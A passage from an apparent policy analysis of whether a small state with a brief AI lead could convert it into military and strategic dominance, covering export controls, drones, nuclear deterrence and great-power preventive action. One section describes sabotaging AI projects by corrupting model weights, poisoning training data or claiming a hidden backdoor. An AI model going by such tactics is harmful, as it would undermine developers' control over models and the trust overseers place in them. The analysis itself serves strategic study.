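The Dutch record shows how hard it is to use this power independently. In 2018 the government allowed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. American officials lobbied against the sale, and in 2019 the government let the licence lapse. In 2023 it agreed to restrict some of ASML's less advanced machines as well. The United States went further that October and claimed control over certain older models if they contained any American parts. The Netherlands took back the licensing of those models in 2024 by adopting similar restrictions.

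The Netherlands has kept some freedom, and China still provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. But ASML can't easily do without American technology, and the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence. American pressure also played a part in the Nexperia dispute. Court papers showed that US officials told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape American restrictions.

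Taiwan has openly tried to use its chip exports as leverage at least once. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office there, and suspended them two days later. Restricting exports to the United States, its main source of weapons, would be much riskier. Taiwan also imports about 95% of its energy and has kept only around 11 days' supply of natural gas, so a country with a navy could retaliate by blocking fuel shipments long before a chip embargo had its full effect.

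If the leading developer were in the Netherlands, withholding lithography machines would do little to a rival within six months, because the rival's data centres and its suppliers' factories would keep working. If the developer were in Taiwan, withholding chips would do more. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a rival that received no new chips for six months would have about 55% of the compute it had expected. That would help the leader, but an American rival that started with ten times the leader's compute would still have more than five times as much.

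### Buying time

Stockpiles work well for components that each robot needs in small amounts. If a humanoid robot uses three kilograms of magnets, a million robots need 3,000 tonnes, or about 1% of a year's world output. The magnets would cost a few hundred million dollars and keep for years in a dry warehouse. Precision gears and control chips cost more but are also easy to store. A state could buy a year's supply of all three before it had any AI lead, when the purchases would attract less attention.

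AI chips are poorly suited to stockpiling because newer ones soon surpass them. The state would do better to install every chip it could get, on its own soil and under its own control. Abecassis and colleagues accept that a group of mid-sized countries might begin by renting computing power abroad, but warn that this creates serious vulnerabilities over time. A state with a short lead would have no time to move from rented computing power to its own.

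Long-term contracts can secure a place in the queue, which is valuable when transformers take two years to arrive. They protect a buyer from being outbid by richer competitors, but not from governments that block exports. Huawei had contracts with TSMC, and Sweden had ordered American fighters before 1940, but the US government stopped further deliveries to both. A state that uses contracts should therefore insist on early delivery, even at a much higher price.

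Replacing a foreign supplier or material has usually taken years. China withheld rare earths from Japan during a dispute in 2010, and Japan then took about a decade to cut China's share of its supply from roughly 90% to 60%. AI could shorten the design work, such as redesigning a robot's arms and legs to carry motors without rare-earth magnets, which already exist but are usually heavier for the same power. The state would still have to build and test the replacement with whatever machine tools it had left.

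Rapid growth would also use up a stockpile quickly. A state that began with a million robots and tried to match an economy fifty times its size by building more would need roughly 50 million. Their magnets would weigh 150,000 tonnes, about half of the world's annual output, nearly all of which comes from China.

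## Turning an AI lead into military power

With enough chips, a state could start using a better AI model to analyse intelligence, plan operations and attack computer networks within days of getting it, because these uses need almost no magnets, motors or machine tools. Drones and air defences also need factories. An army that can hold territory, or a nuclear force that can survive an attack, takes years to build and is easier to protect in a large country. In six months, a small state could make full use of its AI for computer-based work and build more drones, but it would have barely started building an army.

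### Intelligence, planning and cyber operations

Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* cites media reports that the US National Security Agency may already have used Anthropic's Mythos model for cyberattacks while adversaries had no access to it. By late May 2026, a few American companies had a two-month head start with the most capable model. An executive order then gave the US government exclusive access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release.

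Leicht explains that such short leads could matter in cyber conflict. For many jobs a model only has to be good enough, but there one side's AI competes directly with the other's, so how good it has to be depends on the opponent. A small state could therefore gain something from a lead of a few months without building anything.

Better software can also make existing weapons more effective. Ukraine's Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers into one picture of the battlefield. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that information now moves fast enough to cut the time between spotting a target and firing at it to minutes, and sometimes seconds.

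No country has yet disarmed a large opponent by cyberattack. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's army relied on. Starlink terminals began to arrive within a week, and Ukraine kept fighting. A superintelligence might break into so many systems at once that engineers could not keep up with the repairs, but this is conjecture. The attacker would also need forces ready to exploit the confusion while it lasted.

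### Drones, air defence and territory

Ukraine has shown that a small economy can mass-produce drones. It reportedly made 4 million in 2025, with a great deal of foreign aid and an economy about a third the size of Israel's. Zagorodnyuk reports that drone units make up 20% of Ukraine's forces and cause more than 80% of enemy casualties. Many of the early drones were Chinese models or used Chinese parts, so a small state that copied this approach would need other suppliers or a large stockpile.

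An AI lead might help most by speeding up weapons redesign. Ukrainian units and manufacturers change their drones within months, weeks or sometimes days as Russia finds ways to stop them. AI could speed up these changes and help drones navigate and recognise targets without a pilot. Zagorodnyuk considers fully autonomous weapons immature, however, and people still provide most of the intelligence behind drone warfare.

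Air defence also depends on cheap production. Russia has recently sent almost a thousand long-range drones against Ukraine in a single night. When 19 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, intercepting them cost far more than the drones did. Ukraine defends itself partly with cheap interceptor drones, and its methods now help protect some American bases in the Middle East.

Zagorodnyuk thinks these weapons currently favour the defender, because drones quickly find and attack any large force that moves. A War on the Rocks article disputes that drones amount to a new way of war, but agrees that they have produced a stalemate. A stalemate would suit a small state that only wanted to survive, but it would be a serious problem for Kokotajlo's Israel, which would eventually have to expand to stay ahead.

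Ground robots have become common, but they have not solved this problem. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Ukraine's robots completed more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, four times as many as in January. These included supply deliveries and evacuations. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an attack that Russian drones defeated. Axe thinks a later attempt might succeed because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

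Small states also have little room to move factories away from an attacker. In 1941 the Soviet Union moved about 1,500 large factories east, out of the German army's reach. Ukraine now has drones that strike up to 300 kilometres behind the front. Nowhere in Israel, Switzerland or Singapore is that far from a border or coast, so a small state would have to defend its new factories where they stood.

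### Is six months worth fifty years?

Kokotajlo argued that AI would make the small state's weapons so advanced that being outnumbered would hardly matter. If progress were a hundred times as fast as normal, a six-month lead would equal fifty years of normal progress. He asked readers to imagine Israel's armed forces from some year in the twentieth century fighting American forces from fifty years earlier. He thought Israel would win even with a lead of 20 years, or perhaps 40.

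The historical examples come from Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought one of the new ships could defeat all the old ones combined. He expected fighter planes to beat planes from thirty years earlier until the newer planes ran out of ammunition. He also pointed to colonial wars, in which small, technologically advanced countries regularly beat large empires.

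At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army killed more than 10,000 opponents and lost about 50 men. But about two-thirds of that army was Egyptian or Sudanese, so Britain depended on local soldiers. Two years earlier, at Adwa, Ethiopia had used a much larger force and rifles bought from Europe to defeat an Italian army. A technological advantage mattered much less once the other side could buy modern weapons.

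In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo admitted that his earlier argument had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. If everyone finds ideas ten times as fast, a leader needs ten times as many secrets to stay a year ahead. He still believed that a 30-year lead would have been decisive at any time since the Industrial Revolution, though he had not studied the question in detail.

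His arithmetic for Israel is correct, since half a year at 100 times the normal rate of progress is equivalent to 50 years, but progress would have to run at that rate for the whole six months. If it rose steadily from the normal rate to 100 times that rate, the gap at the end would be about 25 years. If it rose exponentially, with most of the acceleration near the end, the gap would be about 11 years. The 2019 essay valued a six-month lead at 15 to 150 years, but at its assumed pace of 10 to 100 times normal, the range should be 5 to 50 years.

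Even a country with a real fifty-year lead would need enough ammunition. A fighter of the 1990s could carry about eight air-to-air missiles. Even if every missile hit, shooting down the 96,318 military aircraft that American factories built in 1944 would take about 12,000 full loads. Comparing Israel in 1995 with the United States in 1944 is also misleading because Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons by then, while the United States had no working bomb until July 1945. Any great power that Israel faced today would have nuclear weapons too.

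### From a design to a weapon in service

The weakest premise is that new weapons would enter service as fast as AI could design them. In 1940, North American Aviation built the first airframe of its Mustang fighter in about 100 days, but the plane did not see combat until May 1942, after flight tests, changes and the start of mass production. Designing it a hundred times faster would have saved about three months out of two years.

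Suppose AI speeds up a share *f* of the work of developing and producing a weapon a hundredfold, and the rest takes as long as before. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / 100)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up | Normal progress in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 times | 1 year |
| 90% | 9 times | 4.6 years |
| 99% | 50 times | 25 years |
| All | 100 times | 50 years |

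Kokotajlo assumed that factories would speed up along with research. If robots did the slow half of the work ten times as fast, and AI did the other half a hundred times as fast, six months would yield as much work as nine years at the normal pace. This could still be a large military advantage. But the robots would have to exist first, and Binder expects an automated economy to take several years to double for the first time.

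The share also depends on the weapon. Improving a cyber tool involves almost entirely thinking and testing on computers, so a hundredfold speed-up in research might carry over nearly in full. A drone needs only a small factory and a few new parts, while a submarine takes years to build even from a finished design. The fifty-year figure is therefore most plausible for weapons that need the least industry.

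### What the 1991 Gulf War says about technology

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that better weapons do not always produce an easy victory. In the Gulf War, the American-led coalition defeated an army of hundreds of thousands in less than six weeks and lost only 240 of its 795,000 troops. Biddle thinks this result depended on the combination of advanced weapons, skilled attackers and Iraqi mistakes, though many people credited the coalition's technology.

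His main case is the Battle of 73 Easting, in which American armoured cavalry advanced through a sandstorm and destroyed an Iraqi Republican Guard brigade. The Iraqis had put their tanks behind piles of sand, which gave away their positions and could not stop a shell. Their forward observers also failed to warn them that the Americans were coming. Researchers had reconstructed the battle in enough detail to rerun it in a computer simulation, changing one condition at a time.

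| Conditions in the simulation | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As in the real battle, with both Iraqi errors | 2 |
| Iraqis get a warning but are still behind sand piles | about 2 |
| Iraqi tanks well dug in but without a warning | 5 |
| Both Iraqi errors corrected | almost 50 |
| Both errors, but Americans lack thermal sights | 16 |
| Both errors, but Americans lack thermal sights and control of the air | 40 |
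| Both errors, but American formation strung out | more than 25 |

With both Iraqi errors corrected, the simulated Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles, although they kept all their advanced equipment. Their thermal sights could detect heat through the sandstorm from far away, but could not detect tanks below ground level. The Iraqi crews could stay hidden until the Americans were close enough for ordinary sights, so the Americans lost their advantage in range.

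Other evidence fits this pattern. The US Marines fought mostly with tanks from the 1960s and lost fewer of them than the Army did. At the US Army's main training centre, units with the most modern tanks usually lost mock battles to a very skilled opponent using simulated Soviet tanks. Biddle concluded that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but makes much less difference when both sides are skilled. *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Biddle 2023) similarly describes the changes in that war as evolution and finds no strong case for calling them a revolution.

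These findings suggest that better weapons would help a small state with skilled forces against a poorly trained enemy, even if it were outnumbered, as the attackers were at 73 Easting. Better weapons would help much less against the United States, whose forces are also skilled, and the small state's soldiers would have little time to learn to use them. AI might also improve the soldiers' skill by planning attacks and spotting an opponent's mistakes, but no army has yet shown that it can gain skill this way within months.

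Biddle's simulations cover a single battle, and the difference in technology was far smaller than fifty years. Digging in defeated thermal sights, but it might not defeat a weapon that nobody has thought of yet. His work is a good reason to doubt that a modest lead would win a war, but a weaker reason to doubt that an enormous lead would.

### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

A weapon is worth more if rivals cannot copy it quickly. Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying has become much harder as weapons have grown more complex. Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but China has had far more trouble building fighter jets to rival America's, despite modern communications and industrial spying.

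Turning an AI lead into military power is difficult partly because much of the knowledge required is the unwritten know-how of experienced engineers. An article by the Gillis in War on the Rocks quotes a former US defence secretary and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Modern weapons also leave very little room for error. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) points out that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

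This supports Kokotajlo's side of the earlier dispute over copying. A rival that stole the design of an advanced aircraft might still need years to build it, while the small state kept improving its own. But a small state without an aircraft-engine industry would face the same difficulty, even with a perfect design. Sweden's Gripen is a very good fighter, but it uses an American engine. Israel cancelled its own Lavi fighter in 1987 and still flies American fighters.

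Simple weapons are easier to build and copy. Russia began by using Iranian long-range drones and now mass-produces its own improved versions. A small state could probably field a new drone within its six-month lead, but a rival could take apart a crashed one and soon build many more. More complex weapons would keep their advantage longer, but the small state is less able to produce them in time.

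This comparison assumes that people do the engineering. An AI that could learn from every test and guide every machine tool might need much less of the experience the Gillis describe. The small state would benefit first, and its rivals would benefit once their AI was as good.

### A small population with automated forces

Binder claims that a thinly populated state could outgun a populous one. He assumes that machines would make the weapons without any defence workers, and that the state would need ever fewer soldiers to use them. At his price of $30,000 each, a million general-purpose robots would cost $30 billion, or about 5% of Israel's annual output. Military versions would cost more, and many would not last long in combat.

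The main difficulty is time. In Binder's model of the transition, American robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. An economy one-fiftieth the size would reach several hundred thousand, or perhaps a million, on the same schedule. During a six-month lead, the small state would therefore have only a partly automated army. The best evidence of what such an army can do comes from Ukraine.

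Machines have allowed Ukraine to hold its lines with fewer people, but it still needs soldiers. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don't have infantry’*, reports that machines hold a growing share of the front against a much larger, nuclear-armed opponent. Kullab (2026), in *Ukraine faces a shortage of troops to relieve tired fighters*, found some units at half strength in October 2026, with too few troops to make full use of the advantages drones had given them. A deputy battalion commander near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, said he barely had enough people and equipment to hold his sector.

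Empty stretches of the front in Ukraine are dangerous even when drones watch them. In Meduza's *As gaps widen along the front* (2025), soldiers described gaps of 200 to 700 metres, and sometimes a kilometre, between infantry positions, and Russian troops slipped through. Kasopoglu's *Ukraine Military Situation Report* states that Russia at one point had more than 150,000 troops around Pokrovsk, a single part of the front, which is equal to about 1.5% of Israel's population.

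Drones have also created new jobs. An expert told the Kyiv Independent that some Ukrainian units had plenty of drones but no pilots. Better AI could remove this shortage, which is probably the strongest support from Ukraine for Binder's claim. The army would still need people or very capable robots to search buildings, repair equipment and guard prisoners.

Occupying a defeated country would take many more. The US Army's 2006 manual on fighting insurgencies suggested at least 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For the United States, with about 340 million people, this comes to 6.8 million, more than two-thirds of Israel's population. Robots to do the work would cost about $200 billion at Binder's price, a third of Israel's annual output. A small state might instead try to force a surrender without an occupation, but a nuclear-armed country would be very hard to coerce.

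### Why a nuclear power could still retaliate

A great power can make an attack on it disastrous, even if it loses the war, as long as some of its nuclear weapons survive. The United States and Russia each deploy about 1,700 warheads on submarines and land-based missiles and at bomber bases, and China has at least 600. A single American missile submarine can carry about 90.

Suppose an attacker had to destroy 1,000 warheads and had a 99% chance of destroying each one. About ten would be expected to survive. If the results were independent, the chance that none survived would be

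0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. Even a 50% chance of destroying them all would require a success rate of about 99.93% for each. In practice the results are not independent, because destroying one submarine destroys all its warheads, and an attack on communications could affect many weapons at once. But the attacker would also have to succeed the first time, without ever having tested the whole plan.

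Analysts have suggested several ways technology could weaken this protection. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that more accurate weapons and better sensors were making missiles easier to find and destroy. AI could help by searching large volumes of sensor data for submarines and mobile launchers. It could also interfere with the communications that carry launch orders, or direct defences against the few missiles that survived an attack.

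Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn warned in a 2018 RAND study that such systems could be dangerous even if they did not work, because a country that believed its weapons were about to become useless might use them early or put them on hair-trigger alert. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani concluded in 2025 that deterrence would probably survive AI. Submarines are hard to find for physical reasons, and a country that fears detection can add decoys, move its launchers more often or build more of them.

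These countermeasures take time, which gives the leading state some advantage if its AI suddenly improves. But a small state would also need sensors across the oceans, weapons that could reach every target, and large numbers of interceptors, none of which it could build in six months. Cyberattacks on nuclear communications are the more serious possibility because they need much less industry. Even a successful cyberattack might only delay retaliation. Britain, for example, gives its submarine commanders sealed orders in case the government is destroyed.

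### A small state with its own nuclear weapons

Israel is the only small state considered here that is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, though it has never confirmed this. Outside analysts usually estimate that it has around 90 warheads, which it could deliver by aircraft, land-based missile and perhaps submarine. An opponent that tried to invade Israel or destroy its government would risk nuclear retaliation, whatever happened to Israel's AI.

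Israel's nuclear arsenal would protect it much less against smaller attacks. It did not stop Egypt and Syria from attacking Israeli-held territory in 1973, or Iran from firing hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel in 2024 and 2025. Using a nuclear weapon in response to an embargo, a cyberattack or a strike on a data centre would invite a far worse attack. Israel's missiles also probably cannot reach most of the United States, so Israel could threaten American forces and allies in its region more easily than American cities.

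Israel would suffer far more than the United States in any nuclear exchange between them. About 4 million of its 10 million people live in and around Tel Aviv. If Israel destroyed 99% of a thousand American warheads, the remaining ten could destroy most of the country. It would be much easier for Israel to use AI to protect its own weapons than to find all of America's, because it could concentrate on a few bases and submarines.

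Sweden, Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have never had nuclear weapons and have promised by treaty not to acquire them. Sweden and Switzerland considered building them but gave up the idea. Without allies willing to protect them, these states would have no nuclear deterrent against a great power's threats, even if their AI were six months ahead.

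## How great powers could respond

A great power that saw a small state pull ahead in AI would have to decide whether to stop it while that was still possible. In Kokotajlo's scenario, Israel outgrows every other country only if they leave it alone. The theory of *preventive action* (pressure or force against a rival before it becomes too strong to stop) gives reasons to think they might intervene, even if Israel planned no harm.

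### Why a promise would not be enough

War destroys things that both sides want, so two states can nearly always find a bargain that leaves each better off than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains why they may fight anyway. States hide their strength and bluff about their resolve, so each may misjudge the other. A state that is growing stronger also cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain, because no higher authority can enforce it.

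The lack of binding promises can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other. In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept once its rival had the upper hand, not because it expects an invasion later. In 1914 German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and break up Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia could have promised not to, but once it was stronger it would have had good reason to break that promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany much more willing to risk a war, but did not cause the war by itself.

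Israel would also struggle to reassure the United States. It could promise never to dictate terms of trade or dominate its region, but a year later it might be strong enough to break the promise without serious consequences. A rival might also fear losing its own AI programme. Amadori and colleagues describe the expectation that a state with a decisive strategic advantage would use threats or force to shut down all other AI programmes.

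Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, studied how the United States could reassure its rivals, and the difficulties they found would apply to a small state too. A penalty for breaking a promise might look large today but be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. Leaders also change, and even the same leaders may want more once domination is within reach. Patell and Guest think promises could still help if rivals doubt that such power is possible or that the country ahead in AI would abuse it, since a little reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

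Robert Powell (2006) reduces the argument to a short condition. A patient state that expects its rival to grow stronger will prefer war now if

rise in the rival's chance of winning × (1 − share destroyed by war) > share destroyed by war

If war destroyed a tenth of everything at stake, a rise of just over 11 percentage points would be enough. If it destroyed three-tenths, the rise would have to be about 43 points. Only the rise between one round of bargaining and the next counts. A state that grows slowly can make a concession to offset each small shift, but a state about to grow enormously by the next round has no concession large enough to offset it.

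Powell's condition assumes that war is a contest that settles everything. A simpler rule for more limited actions, such as sabotage, includes the chance of failure. Under this rule, a great power acts if the loss it would avoid, multiplied by the chance of success, is greater than what it would lose by acting. Suppose a great power and a small state are dividing influence worth 100 points, and the small state's rise would take 40 of those points from the great power.

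| Situation | Loss before the next round of bargaining | Chance that action stops the rise | Expected gain from acting | Cost of acting | Act now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise takes ten years | 4 | 80% | 3.2 | 10 | no |
| Rise takes six months | 40 | 80% | 32 | 10 | yes |
| Six months, unreliable strike | 40 | 20% | 8 | 10 | no |
| Six months, cheap sabotage | 40 | 20% | 8 | 2 | yes |
| Six months, risk of nuclear retaliation | 40 | 80% | 32 | 60 | no |

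These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the small state's difficulty. It needs to grow very fast to outpace everyone else, and that speed gives a great power its strongest reason to act. A great power would probably start with inexpensive, deniable methods, because they are worth trying even when they are unlikely to succeed.

Powell adds another motive, the cost of living with a dangerous rival. In 1953 President Eisenhower considered whether the expense of having to stay ready indefinitely for instant retaliation against the Soviet Union might justify starting a war, though he did not start one. A great power facing constantly improving Israeli weapons might make the same calculation about a much weaker opponent.

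A great power's response would depend partly on whether it could see the mobilisation. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro point out in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military programmes that a state chooses to start. If rivals can see such a programme, their threat of war should deter the state from starting it. War becomes possible when they cannot tell whether the programme exists. A small state that mobilised openly might therefore receive an ultimatum early, while one that hid its work might be attacked on a suspicion that could be false.

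### Eight responses, from a job offer to a missile

A great power has many options short of war. The table lists them in rising order of force, with rough estimates of timing.

| Response | Time to take effect | Warning needed | Would copied weights or dispersed data centres defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy or hire away the developer | weeks for staff, months or more for a company | little | no, because the people leave |
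| Offer an alliance with conditions | months | enough time to negotiate | no, because the state agrees to share |
| Deny exports | months | months, before the goods arrive | no, but chips already delivered keep running |
| Organise an embargo | weeks to months | weeks, to persuade other suppliers | partly, because AI keeps running while factories stop |
| Steal the weights | days, once spies have access | months or years, to gain access | no, more copies give thieves more chances |
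| Sabotage the project | days to months, once inside | months or years, to gain access | partly, if clean backups survive |
| Seize the developer | days | weeks, to move forces | partly, if the state has chips elsewhere |
| Attack | hours | days or weeks, to locate targets | partly, if many sites stay hidden or protected |

Hiring away the developer's staff is the gentlest method and one of the fastest. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, an American start-up, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. A small state could forbid the sale of its developer but would find it harder to forbid resignations. Hiring would become less effective once AI did most of the research.

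A conditional alliance would let the great power share the lead instead of destroying it. The United States might offer chips and protection in return for copies of the best models and a say over their use. A small state might accept because, in Fearon's theory, a rising state can avoid an attack by giving away some of its new strength. European powers once similarly expected a state that gained land to let its rivals gain some too. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) mentions demilitarised zones and abandoned weapons programmes as other ways of limiting future power.

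Blocking exports works slowly against a state that already has its chips, and an embargo works only if nearly every supplier joins it. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut off Qatar and closed its only land border, through which about 40% of its food had come. Turkey and Iran sent food within days, and Qatar kept selling gas. The blockade ended in January 2021 without Qatar accepting its neighbours' 13 demands. An embargo on robot parts could do more damage, since fewer countries make them, but it would have to include both China and America's allies.

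Theft may be the most attractive response for a great power with plenty of chips. If the United States stole an Israeli model and had fifty times Israel's compute, it could run fifty times as many copies. The theft would end Israel's lead without destroying anything. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and that security good enough to stop a superpower could take years to build. But the great power would need to keep its access, because any stolen copy would soon be out of date.

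A state could try to deter theft of a developer's model weights by threatening punishment. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit in advance to responses such as sanctions if another state steals American model weights. Few small states could impose sanctions that would hurt a great power, although a developer could refuse to sell that power its future products.

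Saboteurs could corrupt the weights, poison the training data, or interfere with the software that handles faulty chips. Training runs often go wrong without sabotage, so the developer might not notice an attack. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel. It destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010 while operators saw normal readings. Iran soon replaced them, but a delay of a few months would be enough to erase a six-month lead.

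Oscar Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that an attacker could claim to have planted a hidden backdoor in a model, whether or not it had. The owner might then hesitate to let the model run its weapons, and a small state would have few other models to fall back on.

A great power can most easily seize property already on its own soil, such as rented servers or bank deposits. Taking a data centre in Israel or Singapore would require an invasion. The defenders could save the model's weights on a portable drive, since a trillion parameters at one byte each take up only a terabyte, but they could not carry away the thousands of chips they would need to stay ahead.

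An attack from the air would be faster. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, no current defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and could cost a total of several hundred billion dollars, more than Israel's annual budget. The attacker could also sabotage the site during construction.

A cheaper defence is to disperse the chips. A state with 1% of the world's compute could spread them over 24 sites drawing about 10 megawatts each. An attacker would have to find more targets, but a large air force could still manage 24. The attacker could also bomb the power stations or cut the cables that let the sites work together. The staff would be vulnerable too. Delaney lists assassinations of leading researchers among the possible responses, and Israel killed several Iranian nuclear scientists in June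 2025.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang believe great powers could use the threat of such attacks to restrain each other. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return.

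One argument holds that states would disable a rival's superintelligence project before it finished, because they would fear both possible outcomes. If the rival kept control of the superintelligence, their survival would depend on its goodwill. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Expecting this response, no state would make an open bid for dominance, and each would have to develop AI at a pace the others could tolerate.

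The proposed responses escalate from spying on a project to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or power plants, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. To keep this from turning into a general war, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states explain in advance what they would do, allow inspections, and build large data centres far from cities. It also advises against fortifying the data centres, because a rival might see strong defences as preparation for a bid for dominance.

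Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state which stops its project under threat loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat would still force the state to spend on protection and might push it toward less dangerous methods. They add that if the state hardened its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would learn its intentions. This reply defends sabotage as a way to slow an opponent, but it does not show that the opponent would choose to stop.

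Finding and hitting the targets is also a problem. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence on a rival's progress would also rarely be reliable enough to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, where they would be safe from conventional attack. They add that most laboratories have poor security and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

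Analysts also disagree about when to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes that outsiders must be able to observe some level of AI progress and interrupt it before anyone builds a system smarter than people. *Superintelligence Strategy* draws the line at fully automated AI research. MIRI's David Abecassis objects that the step from there to superintelligence might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years, and add that a threat can work without a precise line. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has shut the grid down.

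In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney doubt the comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is unmistakable and the victim usually knows whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by disabling the project, so the threat matters even if nobody can identify the saboteur. But this assumes that sabotage works. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI improves computer security enough to defeat covert attacks, only missiles will be left, and a peace that depends on them would be dangerously unstable.

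Delaney estimated the odds of the central prediction. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these give about 25%.

### When one side is small

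Deterrence between a great power and a small state would be barely mutual. The United States could threaten a few dozen Israeli sites, while Israel would have to threaten several American developers and thousands of data centres. Some small states also could not follow the advice to keep the peace by building data centres far from cities. Israel can build in the Negev, but Singapore has no land far from a city.

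Cyberattack is the small state's best chance of restoring the balance. If its AI were much better at finding software flaws, it might disrupt the leading American training runs. But it would have to keep several companies offline for months, and each attack would give the United States a new reason to use force. Even Israel's nuclear weapons would not help it respond to a corrupted training run.

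The two later steps in Delaney's estimate would become more likely, because a great power would have less reason to fear retaliation and the small state would have more reason to back down. If both rose from 60% to 90%, the total probability would be about 57%. But a great power might find it much harder to believe that Israel could leave it powerless than that the United States or China could. If the first step fell from 70% to 30% as a result, the total would return to about 24%. Action would then depend mainly on whether a great power took the threat seriously.

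The small state would also have more than one government to worry about. If the United States, China and Russia each had an independent 30% chance of acting, the chance that at least one would act would be 66%. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing or sabotaging the best models. Russia would have less to lose from a world without advanced AI than a country that hoped to lead in AI.

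Even a friendly great power could have reason to intervene, because an AI that escaped control in Israel would threaten Israel's allies as well. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists both fear of uncontrolled AI and fear of a rival's power as motives for sabotage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would allow narrowly targeted airstrikes on a superintelligence project as a last resort, after diplomacy had failed. Such a treaty would be far easier to enforce against Singapore than against China.

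### What stronger states have done before

States have often tried to stop smaller rivals from expanding their trade or naval power or acquiring nuclear weapons, though none has yet attacked another to stop it from leading in AI.

In 1672 the Dutch Republic had about two million people and the richest trade in Europe. Louis XIV of France, who ruled about ten times as many people, resented its commercial power and its efforts to block his northward expansion. Charles II of England wanted a larger share of its trade. The two kings and two allied German bishoprics attacked together, and French troops occupied much of the country within weeks. The Dutch flooded a belt of land in front of Amsterdam, their navy prevented an English landing, and Spain and the Holy Roman Emperor came to their aid. England made peace in 1674, and the Republic kept its independence and its territory. The two kings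 acted at least as much from greed as from fear of Dutch growth, since the Republic was already near its peak.

Britain acted more narrowly in 1807. Its ministers feared that Napoleon would force neutral Denmark to give him its fleet, so they demanded that the Danes hand it to Britain instead. When Denmark refused, a British force landed near Copenhagen and shelled the city for three nights, killing many civilians. The Danes surrendered their fleet in September, less than two months after the British government decided to act. But Denmark then joined Napoleon's side and fought on until 1814.

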